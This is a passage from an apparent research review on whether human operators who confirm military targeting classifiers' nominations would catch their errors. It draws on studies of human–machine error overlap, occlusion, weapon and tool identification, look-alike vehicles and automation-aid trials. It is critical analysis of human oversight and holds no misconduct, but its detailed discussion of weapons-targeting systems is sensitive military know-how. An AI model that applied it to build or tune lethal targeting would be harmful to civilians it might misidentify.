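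A second machine may be a better checker if it is a different type of model. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compared models image by image on corrected ImageNet labels. Language models that accept pictures formed a separate group, and their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other classifiers.

### Do better classifiers keep the errors that people make?

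The worker was also wrong on between 26% and 31% of the errors made by each of Liu and colleagues' thirteen classifiers, with no clear trend from the least accurate classifier to the most accurate. So there is no sign here that better classifiers stop making absurd errors first and keep making the ones that people also make, which would lower the catch rate, as in the earlier example. But the thirteen differed little in accuracy, and all had learned from the same kind of labels.

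Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) made a larger comparison in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. They turned programs that generate pictures from text into classifiers. In one version, the program adds random noise to a test picture, then tries to restore the picture once for each category, using descriptions such as "a bad photo of a dog" and "a bad photo of a car". It picks the category whose restoration is closest to the original. The researchers compared the classifiers' answers with 85,120 judgements by 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures.

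Accuracy and κ did not always rise together. ResNet-50 was right on 56% of the pictures and had a κ of 0.21 with people. A later network, ViT-L, was right on 73% and had the same κ. The much larger ViT-22B was right on 80% and had a κ of 0.26. Imagen, a picture generator from Google, was right on 71% and had the highest κ, 0.31, which was still well below the agreement between two people.

These altered pictures were becoming a poor test, because classifiers trained on pictures from all over the web have already seen plenty of blur and noise. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six stranger distortions for *LAION-C*, including mosaics made of other photographs and pictures cut into bent vertical strips. They tested 19 people over 11,400 trials, 58 vision models, and the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models matched or beat the best people, but κ between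 people and vision models still ranged from about 0 to 0.4, as it had for older models. Li and colleagues concluded that the models had become more accurate but not more human-like.

A low κ doesn't mean that people would catch most of a classifier's errors. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that κ must approach zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, whatever errors remain. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of pictures and a person errs on 20%, including every picture the classifier gets wrong. Their κ is only 0.08, but the person would catch none of the classifier's errors. When people are used to confirm a classifier's identifications, the share of its errors that they also make is more informative than κ, but most of this literature doesn't report it.

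Some newer models appear to err more like people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on perceptual grouping, which is seeing which parts of a display belong together. Thirty-four were more accurate than people. Of these, 30 were less consistent with people than people were with each other, typically reaching 78% of that level. The other four, all closed commercial models, matched that level, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. If such a model nominated targets, its errors might overlap with an operator's about as much as a second operator's would, though perceptual grouping is very different from recognizing a weapon.

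The overlap also depends on how hard the pictures are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorted the distortions in existing data on altered pictures by how much each reduced human accuracy. Models that learn from pictures and text together, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

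When pictures were moderately distorted, people tended to misidentify the same ones and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues call these "false leads", because the picture obscures the right answer and suggests a particular wrong one. Models also gave some of the same wrong answers. When the distortion was severe, people's errors had less in common, and for some distortions the κ between people and convolutional networks (the type that includes ResNet-50) fell almost to zero. A hoe that looks like a rifle is a false lead, so the results for moderately distorted pictures are probably the better guide to ambiguous objects.

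*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tested whether models notice impossible changes in a scene, and found that people and models often failed the same questions but rarely chose the same wrong answer. When there are many possible answers, such a disagreement would alert a supervisor even though both answers were wrong. Asking an operator to confirm a target gives less protection, because the operator only decides whether the object is a target. If the classifier labels a hoe a rocket launcher and the operator mistakes it for a rifle, the operator will confirm the target unless the difference between the weapons prompts a second look.

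Larger models also make some errors that smaller ones avoid. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined questions about pictures that smaller models had answered correctly and larger ones had not. Human raters judged 84.3% of these cases to be real errors and attributed the rest to faulty or ambiguous reference answers. People could therefore recognize most of the errors, but the raters were reviewing answers rather than labelling the pictures blind, so the figure doesn't measure how often people would catch such errors.

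Many of the differences between models are also within the margin of error. Klein and colleagues bootstrapped κ for the 52 models in an earlier benchmark, recalculating it on repeated random samples of the original trials. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models, but the uncertainty ranges of models ranked next to each other overlapped. In their simulations, even 400 trials left a 95% range about 0.2 wide, as large as many of the differences researchers want to detect. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per judge, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. The 0.05 difference in κ between Imagen and ViT-22B is therefore weak evidence that generating pictures makes a classifier err more like a person.

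The share of classifier errors that people also made was fairly steady across the one set of classifiers for which it can be calculated from published figures, and it may be higher for the best multimodal models. The data do not show that better classifiers make only the errors people make, or that they have stopped making those errors.

### Inherited mistakes and superficial cues

Classifiers can learn human errors from their training labels. If the people who label drone footage often mistake hoes for rifles, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to classify hoes as rifles. An operator who learned the job from similar footage may make the same mistake.

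Careless labelling mistakes seem to affect classifiers less than one might expect. About 18% of the workers' labels in the study by Liu and colleagues were wrong, but every classifier trained on such labels was more accurate than the workers. Random mistakes vary, so they largely cancel out over thousands of pictures. Even classifiers trained on different workers' labels resembled each other more than they resembled any worker. A mistake that most labellers make about the same kind of object would not cancel out.

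Liu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by difficulty. When they used people's response times or disagreement, both people and classifiers did worse on the harder photographs. When they used the classifiers' confidence or agreement, the classifiers' accuracy fell steeply as difficulty rose, but people's fell only slightly (the slopes of a straight-line fit were 1.00 and about 0.1). So photographs that were hard for people were usually hard for classifiers too, but many that were hard for classifiers were easy for people.

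This is the best support from ordinary pictures for the claim that human confirmation removes the easy errors and leaves the dangerous ones. A person checking these classifiers would correct most of their errors, and the rest would tend to be on photographs that people find hard. This evidence doesn't show that the classifiers learned those errors from the labels, since a photograph may contain too little information for anyone to identify the object.

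Faulty labels in the test can hide shared errors, and a machine may not be the best way to identify them. In *On the Limits of Scale*, human raters attributed 15.7% of the apparent errors to faulty or ambiguous reference answers, compared with 2.6% for the language model GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for a Claude model.

Superficial cues, by contrast, cause errors that people don't make. A classifier can learn any feature that tends to appear with a category in its training pictures, even one that has nothing to do with the object. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) cites a skin cancer classifier that had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test. A dermatologist would be unlikely to mistake ink for a symptom. Similarly, a targeting classifier trained on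 footage in which armed men usually stand beside pickup trucks might nominate anyone who stands beside one, while an operator could easily reject a man who is plainly changing a tyre.

Makino and colleagues tested for such differences in breast X-rays. They blurred 720 exams by varying amounts to remove fine detail, then compared how this affected ten radiologists and neural networks. Blurring made microcalcifications, which are tiny white specks, harder for both to detect. It also worsened the networks' performance on soft tissue lesions but had almost no effect on the radiologists'.

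Seven radiologists then marked the most suspicious regions in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only the area outside the marked regions harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, so the networks were evidently relying on fine detail outside those regions. That detail wasn't necessary for the task, because networks trained on blurred images could tell malignant cases from the others about as well.

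When Makino and colleagues pooled the specks and the lesions, the difference between people and networks disappeared. A single κ for all the objects in a military test could likewise hide a large overlap in errors on carried tools and a small one on vehicles. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts in Makino and colleagues' study had cancer, and the study measured which details affected people's and networks' judgments, not whether both misjudged the same patients. People and networks can use different cues and still make the same mistakes because, as Xu and colleagues note, shape and texture often occur together.

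There is some direct evidence that the cues a classifier uses affect how much its errors overlap with people's. Geirhos and colleagues compared networks that relied on shape to different degrees. The overlap with people (κ) was 0.07 for networks that followed shape rather than texture about 21% of the time, and 0.20 for one that did so 81% of the time. Part of that rise may only reflect better accuracy on the cue conflict pictures, where the shape counts as the correct answer. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports that blurring the pictures also made models' errors more like people's. Blurred drone footage might do the same to a targeting classifier by removing fine detail that only the machine was using. The operator would then catch a smaller share of its errors, although nobody in these studies tested that.

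### How far the results apply to targets

The people in these experiments had little time and no background information. Participants in Geirhos and colleagues' study saw each picture for 0.2 seconds, and those in Li and colleagues' study saw it for 2.5 seconds and had 2 more seconds to answer. An operator who can watch a man for several minutes may notice things that a participant could not, so the results probably apply more to hurried confirmation than to long observation.

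Participants also had to choose a category every time, whereas an operator may be able to wait, ask for another view or reject a nomination for lack of evidence. The experiments counted all mistakes alike, so a classifier and an operator could have a high κ because both overlook the same fighters. That would not show whether they also mistake the same civilians for fighters.

The categories were broad as well. LAION-C has a single category for cars and trucks, so participants never had to tell one kind of truck from another. Li and colleagues also removed pictures that showed objects from two categories or required special cultural knowledge, so that each had one clear answer. This makes scoring fair but excludes many cases in which an object could reasonably be two things.

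Weapons occasionally appear in this research. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) describes a Gemini model that mistook a lamp for a second gun in a photograph. Most people with time to look would probably recognize the lamp, but we can't tell from one example how many would make the same mistake at a glance.

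## Tests with occluded people, hand-held objects and look-alike vehicles

The pictures in those experiments rarely showed the ambiguous objects that matter most in targeting. Researchers have tested the identification of partly hidden people, hand-held objects and look-alike vehicles, but usually with human viewers alone or classifiers alone. There are few records of which items both got wrong.

### People and objects partly out of view

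In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), 20 people and 14 neural networks identified objects in the same set of 552 images. The images showed 23 kinds of object, such as dogs, fish and zebras. A third of the objects were fully visible, a third were less than half hidden, and a third were more than half hidden, always by other things actually in the scene. The researchers left out blurred and very small images so that occlusion would be the main difficulty. Each person labelled 200 images, and the human average excludes two people who did consistently worse than the rest.

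| Share of the object hidden | People | Swin (best network) | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% |
| Less than half | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.6% |
| More than half | 80.0% | 77.2% | 58.7% |

Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for people and 17 for Swin from the first row to the last. On a larger set of images, all the networks lost accuracy at roughly the same rate.

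These figures allow a rough estimate of how far occlusion by itself makes errors overlap. Suppose that, within each row of the table, an error by Swin makes a person's error no more likely. Averaged over the rows, a person errs on 13.0% of images and Swin on 15.0%. Both err on

(0.053 × 0.060 + 0.138 × 0.163 + 0.200 × 0.228) / 3 ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4% of images. A person would then misname 16% of the images that Swin misnamed and correct the other 84%. If the errors were independent over the whole set, the person would correct 87%. So the fact that both do worse on hidden objects costs only about three points.

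The person and Swin probably share more errors than estimated, because the images in each row of the table vary in difficulty. A tiger with its head behind a tree is harder to name than one with its tail behind a tree, probably for both the person and Swin. For images that were more than half hidden, the average error rates are consistent with a person who errs on 20% of the images repeating anywhere from none to 88% of Swin's errors.

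People outperformed older networks by a wider margin. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested people and three standard networks on 500 photographs of cars, buses, bicycles, motorbikes and aeroplanes, each with two to four unrelated objects pasted over it. In 77% of the photographs, these objects covered 60% to 80% of the vehicle. People were right 93.3% of the time and the networks between 50% and 63%.

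The human accuracy figure is on the high side. The networks chose from five labels, while people typed whatever name came to mind. Zhu and colleagues dropped the 5,359 of 25,000 typed answers that fitted none of the five vehicle types or more than one. Counting those answers as errors would lower people's accuracy to about 73%.

Even so, the networks made too many errors for people to have shared them all. VGG16, the best of the three, was wrong on 37% of the photographs. If people were wrong on 7%, they could have shared at most 18% of its errors. With the stricter count, that maximum rises to 72%. People could have shared nearly all the errors of a network as accurate as Swin, so as classifiers approach human accuracy, an operator's greater accuracy no longer guarantees that the errors differ.

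Some of the networks' errors had a cause that people are unlikely to share. Zhu and colleagues point out that a network may respond to the obstruction, for example when features tuned to fur react to a cat in front of a car. They also built a model that detects parts such as wheels and licence plates and tests whether their positions are consistent with each other. It classified 67% of the photographs correctly, and the categories it confused were more like the ones people confused. It classified one race car as an aeroplane, partly because both are streamlined. A classifier that identifies objects from their visible parts may be more accurate and still share more of an operator's errors, because both would fill in the missing parts in similar ways.

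Research on detecting people mostly concerns missed detections. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians in street scenes, compared with 3% of fully visible ones. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that hiding any of the body joints it examined, from ankle to nose, made several detectors miss significantly more pedestrians. The detectors also missed more people who stood with their legs together or side-on to the camera. The baseline detector in *DensePed-Lite* (2026) tended to merge neighbours in a crowd into one blob and responded weakly, or not at all, to people at the edge of the image or behind obstacles. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts missed pedestrians by whether street objects, other people or both blocked the view.

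None of this measures false nominations, since these detectors did not have to decide whether anyone was armed.

*Occlusion for Free* notes that the hidden pedestrians its detector found were easier to detect than those it missed. If the same is true of a targeting classifier, it would nominate fewer of the worst-hidden people, which should help the operator. The study also tested a way to flag hidden pedestrians by comparing two estimates of a person's distance from a single camera image, which tend to disagree when part of the body is out of view. The resulting score ranked a heavily hidden pedestrian above a fully visible one about 91% of the time, but a partly hidden pedestrian above a fully visible one only 78% of the time. A flag like this could warn an operator that the view is poor, though it contains no information about who the person is.

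No published test seems to have had people and a classifier judge the same partly hidden fighters and civilians. The closest evidence is the test with dogs, fish and zebras, but its published accuracies don't show whether people and networks misidentified the same animals.

### Weapons, tools and phones

Military laboratories have measured how sharp an image must be for people to identify a hand-held object. In *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, Adomeit (2012) used an infrared camera at four distances to film a person holding each of 13 objects in front of the chest. The objects included rifles, a rocket launcher, an axe and a shovel. Seventeen observers chose from the 13 names with no time limit. Adomeit distinguished three tasks: seeing that the person is carrying something, sorting it as a weapon or civilian equipment, and naming it.

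From the results, Adomeit proposed a provisional standard of 2.5, 3.5 and 5 line pairs for the three tasks, across a critical size of 24 centimetres. A line pair is one dark stripe and one light one, and a camera needs at least two pixels to record it. The pixels can therefore be no larger than about

24 / (2 × 2.5) = 4.8 cm to see that there is an object,

24 / (2 × 3.5) = 3.4 cm to sort it as a weapon or a tool, and

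24 / (2 × 5) = 2.4 cm to name it.

The footage of the man with the hoe, at five centimetres per pixel, falls just short of the first of these standards. By this standard, an operator could barely tell that he was carrying anything. But the standard is an average over 13 objects, and a hoe is much longer than 24 centimetres. It also comes from tests with objects held still in front of the chest, and Adomeit wanted further tests with movement and with other angles and ways of carrying.

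The middle task is the closest to an operator's, because mistaking a shovel for a rifle would endanger a civilian, while confusing two makes of rifle would not. However, the sharpness required for the task doesn't show how often people mistook tools for weapons or weapons for tools. Only the first error could contribute to a false nomination that the operator confirms.

Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006), in *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems*, did similar work with 12 hand-held objects that ranged from innocuous to potentially lethal. They took visible and infrared images from 12 angles and blurred the images by increasing amounts to find the sharpness at which people identified half of them. The results went into US Army models that predict how far away people can identify a target with a given camera.

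Such models depend mainly on sharpness and contrast, and they can overestimate how well people perform when a scene contains look-alikes. In *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* (2024), 11 people searched 150 infrared images for towers. A model from the same Army laboratory predicted that they would find nearly all the towers that were large and clear enough. They found fewer, and the researchers blamed clutter and look-alikes such as telephone poles and light posts. The researchers did not count false alarms, so we can't tell how often someone mistook a pole for a tower.

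Police research uses closer and clearer views. Barton, Bogar and Kovesdi showed police officers and civilians 32 photographs of 16 men pulling something out of a hoodie pocket or a backpack. Each man appeared once with a pistol and once with a phone or wallet, so his appearance could not reveal which object he held. All 16 men were white, so the test can't show whether the man's race affects the judgement.

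A harmless object can mislead most of the people who look at it. BlueSheepdog, a police blog, describes an experiment in which cadets identified objects in dim light. Even at the brightest level and without stress, they most often took a hose for a gun. This account is second-hand and is weak evidence for any particular error rate. But if it is right, the hose was a false lead in Xu and colleagues' sense, and a second cadet would have been a poor check on the first.

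In real encounters, officers have mistaken phones, drills and hose nozzles for guns, sometimes because of how the person held or pointed them. An operator who can't make out the object will rely more on posture, and a classifier trained on pictures of whole people can learn to do the same. Both might then mistake a man aiming a hose for one aiming a rifle. Clothing could also cause shared errors if operators and the people who labelled the training footage both tended to see people in a certain style of dress as fighters.

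Classifiers also mistake harmless objects for guns, as the Gemini model did with the lamp and a school's gun-detection system did with a clarinet. Single cases don't show how often this happens. A gun detector's high accuracy score doesn't show it either, unless the test included many phones, tools and musical instruments.

For weapons and tools, the evidence on people is mainly about how sharp an image they need, and the evidence on classifiers mentioned here is anecdotal. There seems to be no test that gives both the same images and compares their errors object by object.

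### Vehicles that resemble targets

Vehicles have the longest record of military testing, and one test compared people directly with a targeting algorithm. *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection* (Weber, 2005) tested both on the same infrared scenes of open country, with ground targets that ranged from easy to very difficult to see. The algorithm, which an Army laboratory used as a benchmark, relied on features similar to contrast. It found most of the targets that people found, but at any useful detection rate it produced many more false alarms than people did.

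That difference in numbers limits how many false alarms the algorithm and an observer could have had in common. If the algorithm raised five times as many as an observer did, the observer could have shared at most a fifth of them. But Weber's observers searched the scenes themselves, so someone who raised no alarm over a warm rock may never have looked at it. An operator shown the same rock with a box around it has to decide whether it is a target, and might decide wrongly. The observers' low false alarm rate therefore doesn't show how often an operator would catch the algorithm's false alarms.

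When Weber combined the observers' answers by majority vote, false alarms fell significantly. Many of those alarms must have been errors that only a minority of observers made, because a vote can't remove an error that most of them make. Previous experience did not strongly predict how well observers did. The algorithm's confidence score was also a poor guide to whether its detections were correct, so an operator would have gained little from seeing it.

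Ten years earlier, the US Air Force had prepared for a similar comparison. In *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, Turner (1995) tested 12 people on infrared video of low-level flights towards military targets. Air Force researchers were also using the video to test automatic target recognisers. Turner adapted the recognisers' scoring method, which plots the share of targets found against the number of false alarms, to score people too, but left the comparison itself for later work. It would have shown whether people or recognisers raised fewer false alarms, but not whether both raised them over the same objects.

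More is known about which vehicles people confuse. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) describes a 1997 study by O'Kane and colleagues in which 18 tank gunners viewed thermal images of Russian and US military vehicles. When the gunners named a specific vehicle, they were wrong 45% of the time.

O'Kane and colleagues measured how alike two vehicles were by counting the steps between them on a tree of visible features, which first divides wheeled vehicles from tracked ones. The Soviet UAZ-469 and the American M151, both light wheeled vehicles, are one step apart because only the doors on the cab distinguish them. The UAZ-469 and the T62 tank are nine steps apart. A quarter of the gunners' confusions were between vehicles one step apart, and fewer than 5% were between vehicles nine steps apart.

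In a second experiment, the gunners had to name a vehicle every time. Their accuracy correlated at 0.74 with the visibility of the two most important features. Adding distance, size, signal quality and orientation to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.79. This suggests that an operator's success in identifying a pickup truck with a gun on its bed depends mostly on whether the gun is visible, and less on general image quality.

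People can also mistake one vehicle for another more often than the reverse. See and colleagues describe another test, from 1991, in which people identified tanks through visual noise. They usually identified the Abrams tank correctly, but when shown a different tank, the Concept, they said "Abrams" as often as "Concept". An average confusion rate for a civilian truck and a military one may therefore not show how often people mistake the civilian truck for the military one.

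Training affects these confusions too. In *Object Identification Errors Can be Predicted from Attention Biases Acquired During Training*, people learned to name tanks from line drawings. Later, those who had to guess each name before seeing the answer made significantly fewer errors than those who only watched. How people then grouped the drawings predicted many of their confusions. If operators learn from their training which vehicles look alike, an error correlation measured with one group of operators may not apply to another.

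Rockwell International's *Multi-Sensor Feature Level Fusion* (1991) gives an unusually full record of which vehicles a program confused when it labelled 824 vehicles in infrared images. Researchers had drawn boxes around the vehicles by hand, so the program only had to identify them. It labelled 23% of the trucks and 35% of the jeeps as M60 tanks, but only about 5% of the M60s as trucks or jeeps.

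The jeep in those images was the M151, which was also in the gunners' test. The gunners seldom confused vehicles as different as a jeep and a tank, so they would probably have rejected many of the objects that the program wrongly labelled as tanks. But in another set of images, the program made a mistake that a gunner could easily make, labelling 29% of M163s as M113s. The M113 is an armoured personnel carrier, and the M163 is an anti-aircraft gun mounted on the same chassis.

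So one program made some errors that an operator would probably catch and others that an operator might well repeat. This pattern supports the claim that confirmation removes the easy errors and leaves the dangerous ones, but only indirectly, because the gunners and the program saw different images, and modern classifiers may no longer mistake jeeps for tanks. All the vehicles were also military, so the hard confusions were between one lawful target and another.

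Newer tests have the same limitation. In *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems*, d'Acremont, Fablet and colleagues (2019) trained a network on simulated infrared images of tanks, armoured cars and trucks, then tested it on 40,000 real ones. None of its eight categories was for civilian vehicles. The network always picks the most probable category, so it would label a farmer's lorry as one of its eight target types unless another part of the system intervened. These tests don't measure how often current classifiers make this mistake with civilian look-alikes, in infrared or radar images, or how often operators would agree with them.

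### A confuser that did not confuse

See and colleagues tested whether look-alike vehicles mislead operators. Their ten operators, nine airmen and one civilian, included pilots and weapons officers. They searched for a truck-mounted Scud missile launcher in simulated synthetic aperture radar images, which are made from radar echoes. The look-alike was the M-548, a US Army tracked cargo carrier.

Each operator judged 312 different images five times each, for a total of 1,560. An image could contain no vehicles, the launcher alone, one cargo truck alone, or the launcher with one, two or three trucks. (The study's abstract mentions up to four trucks, but no image had more than four vehicles including the launcher.) The researchers also varied the resolution, the number of trees and the direction the launcher faced.

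For each image, the operator chose one of six answers, from "target definitely not present" to "target definitely present". Operators who thought the launcher was there then had to click on it. A click on a truck counted as both a miss and a false alarm, so operators got no credit for answering "present" if they picked the wrong vehicle.

Operators found the launcher 93% of the time, and the false alarm rate was 4%. The number of trucks had no significant overall effect on either rate or on the operators' confidence. Two or three trucks slowed the operators by about a third of a second. When operators correctly reported a launcher, they clicked on it 99.3% of the time, on a truck 0.5% and on something else 0.2%. No operator raised a false alarm on an image without vehicles.

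The one exception came when the launcher faced directly away at the finer resolution setting. Operators then raised more false alarms with two trucks in the image than with none, one or three. If the trucks had been confusing in general, three should have caused at least as many false alarms as two. The researchers had no explanation for the pattern.

See and colleagues suggested that the truck may not have looked enough like the launcher to fool the operators, so the result may not mean that trained operators are hard to fool with look-alike vehicles. The launcher is about 13 metres long and has eight wheels, while the truck is about 6 metres long and has tracks. A machine gun on the truck's cab also left a distinctive "tail" in the radar image. The two vehicles separate at the first branch of the feature tree that O'Kane and colleagues used. The operators did worse when the launcher faced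 directly towards or away from the radar, where both the difference in length and the tail were harder to see.

The researchers had good reason to pick the truck, since a database of radar images listed it as a confuser for the launcher and developers of target recognition programs often used it as one. The truck may have confused some of those programs, in which case operators would almost always catch the error. But a test with this truck alone would have made confirmation look far safer than it is with better look-alikes.

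Researchers therefore need to show that a confuser misleads people before they use it to measure a catch rate. Each of the ten operators in this experiment saw 1,200 images that contained the launcher. At an error rate of 0.5%, they clicked on a truck at most about 60 times in total, which leaves few human errors to compare with a classifier's. A pilot test could have revealed this early by checking whether people judging blind mistook the truck for the launcher more often than they mistook other vehicles for it. For later work, See and colleagues recommended the M-520, a wheeled cargo truck nearly 10 metres long. Like the M-548, it is a military vehicle, so even a successful test with it would not show how often operators mistake a civilian truck for a target.

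### Where joint errors are most likely

None of these studies measured how often operators caught false nominations, so any ranking of the three kinds of object is a judgement based on indirect evidence.

Operators and classifiers are probably most likely to make the same mistake when a person far from the camera is carrying a tool. The measurements on people suggest that a camera can be sharp enough to show that someone is carrying something but too coarse to show whether it is a weapon, and the classifier uses the same image. The main doubt is whether the classifier can extract more from that image than a person can. *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* concluded that AI could detect towers in thermal images at longer range than people could, although the comparison relied partly on a model of human performance. A classifier with that advantage might wrongly nominate fewer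 men carrying hoes as targets, but the operator still could not check its nominations by eye.

An operator and a classifier seem less likely to both misidentify a partly hidden person, provided the operator has time. The evidence is better in one respect, because people and a fairly recent network judged the same images and their accuracy fell at almost the same rate. But they were naming animals and everyday objects, and the overlap in errors that occlusion alone would explain was small. Occlusion is also often temporary, so an operator who can wait may get a clearer view.

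Vehicle cases vary the most. The results from the gunners and the radar operators suggest that a person would usually notice if a civilian vehicle differed from the target in some large, visible way. Neither an operator nor a classifier can tell from the image whether a pickup truck is an unarmed civilian one or the same model driven by fighters. Many real cases fall in between, such as a pickup with something long under a tarpaulin on its bed, and the performance of operators and classifiers on these cases has not been measured well.

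## Simulated combat trials in which operators see the machine's identification

The people in those tests didn't see a machine's identification, so the results can't show whether a label such as "armed person" makes an operator more likely to misidentify an object. Since at least 1980, researchers have studied aids that point out targets, mostly in simulated combat. In the usual design, soldiers or students look for people or vehicles in a series of scenes, sometimes alone and sometimes with an aid that marks or names what it finds. The aid is often simulated, and the experimenters set its reliability by deciding in advance when it will be wrong.

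To measure the aid's influence, they need to compare how people do on the objects it gets wrong with how they do on the same objects unaided. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. Suppose people judge 70% of scenes correctly on their own. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, they judge 80% correctly when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74.

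The aid raised overall accuracy by four points. But if the scenes it got wrong were no harder than the rest, its errors lowered accuracy on those scenes by twenty points. The catch rate depends only on how people perform when the aid is wrong.

None of the results below gives exactly this comparison, but some are close enough for an estimate. The tasks also differ from confirming a machine's identification, because people usually searched a whole scene and picked out the targets themselves. Participants in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) did agree or disagree with a machine, as an operator does, but its advice was about managing uninhabited vehicles, not identifying objects.

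### What changes when the aid's errors are random

When an experimenter assigns the aid's errors at random, the aid no longer tends to fail on the same objects that operators find difficult. It is as likely to mislabel a tractor in full view as a man with a hoe. This makes the aid's influence on operators easier to measure, because any extra human errors on the mislabelled objects must come from the label.

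It also makes the catch rate look too high. In the earlier example of 10,000 civilian objects, the classifier made 390 false nominations, 300 of them of ambiguous objects. If an experimenter spread 390 errors at random over the same 10,000 objects, only about 39 would fall on ambiguous ones. Suppose, as before, that the label raises the operator's error rate on ambiguous objects from 40% to 60% and leaves the 2% rate on easy objects unchanged. The operator would confirm

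351 × 0.02 + 39 × 0.60 ≈ 30

of the false nominations and catch 92%. With the classifier's own errors, the same operator caught only 53%.

The random trial would understate the label's influence too. In that trial, the label would cause about 8 extra errors in 390 false nominations, compared with 60 in 390 with the real classifier. This follows from the assumption that the label influences the operator only on ambiguous objects. An experiment can check that assumption by varying how hard the objects are to see.

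Random errors might also exaggerate or reduce the aid's influence by changing how much people trust it. If the aid occasionally labels an obvious cow as a soldier, people have good reason to check its other answers. They might be less careful with an aid that errs only on hard cases, because they seldom find out that it was wrong.

### How far people follow a wrong answer

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. The students worked either alone or with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The rate of misuse (relying on the aid when it was wrong) was 27%, and the rate of disuse (failing to rely on it when it was right) was 13%. Misuse was more common than disuse at all three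 levels of reliability.

The students would have misjudged some of those slides without the aid, so its influence doesn't account for the whole 27%. If the aid's errors were random, the slides it got wrong were no harder than the others, and the 14-point gap suggests that its answers swayed the students. If its errors fell on slides that were also harder for the students, that difficulty explains part of the gap. The aid could also err by missing a soldier, but only its false reports of a soldier resemble false nominations.

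Professionals also follow an aid, at least when they have been given reason to trust it. In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each radar image contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors, and the analysts clicked on every object they took for a target. In half the blocks of images, red rectangles marked the objects a simulated aid had picked out as targets. The researchers told the analysts what share of the rectangles were on real targets. Each aided block had a matching unaided block made of mirror images, so the two were about equally hard.

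| Share of rectangles on real targets | Targets marked: aided | Targets marked: unaided | Distractors marked: aided | Distractors marked: unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

With the most reliable aid, the analysts found more targets but also mistook more distractors for targets. With the least reliable aid, they did both less often. Their ability to tell targets from distractors did not measurably change, so the aid mainly changed how willing they were to call something a target. The effect on distractors was of borderline statistical significance, which isn't surprising with 12 analysts.

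The table counts all the distractors, whether or not a rectangle surrounded them. The 80% aid raised the error rate on them by almost 10 points. If the rectangles covered a fifth of the distractors and the analysts changed their answers only on those, their error rate inside the rectangles must have risen by nearly 50 points. If the aid instead made the analysts more willing to call any object a target, the error rate might have risen by about 10 points both inside and outside the rectangles. An operator who checks only the objects the aid nominates would do very badly in the first case and only somewhat worse than before in the second.

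Setter and colleagues see the analysts' response as potentially useful, and in one sense it is rational. When four in five rectangles are on real targets, a doubtful object inside a rectangle is more likely to be a target than the same object outside one. But analysts who reason this way will tend to confirm any nomination that is probably right, and an attacker may need much stronger grounds than that before firing on someone who could be a civilian. Setter and colleagues suggest that an aid could show its confidence in each object, so that analysts would relax only where it was very confident. That would work if confidence tracked accuracy, but the algorithm Weber tested had confidence scores that were a poor guide to which of its detections were correct.

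### Errors from a real detector

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) used the errors of a real program, which should occur wherever the program has difficulty. The radar images came from flights over a Florida test range. Every image showed a Scud launcher, a communications van and a German MAN truck. The truck served as a confuser because it resembled the launcher in size, number of axles and engine position. The program put boxes around the four spots that stood out most. It also had a stage that sorted those spots into categories, but the researchers had no output from that stage, so a box meant only that something was there, not that it was a launcher.

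Twelve volunteers, none of whom had worked with radar operationally, clicked on the object they took for the launcher. Each saw 180 images with boxes and the same 180 without them. The table gives the share of images in which they found the launcher.

| Boxes | Open ground | Beside a treeline | Scattered trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 180 images) | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four, none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
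| On the launcher and the truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| On all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

See and colleagues concluded that an aid whose every cue is false is worse than no aid. The drop from 79% to 71% is consistent with that conclusion, but the two figures cover different sets of images. The 79% is an average over all 180 images, while the 71% covers only the 60 on which the program missed every vehicle. Those 60 may have been harder for people too.

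The published averages show how much this matters. Suppose the boxes made no difference when one of them was on the launcher. Then the volunteers' unaided accuracy on those two sets of images was also 80% and 88%, which leaves

3 × 79 − 80 − 88 = 69%

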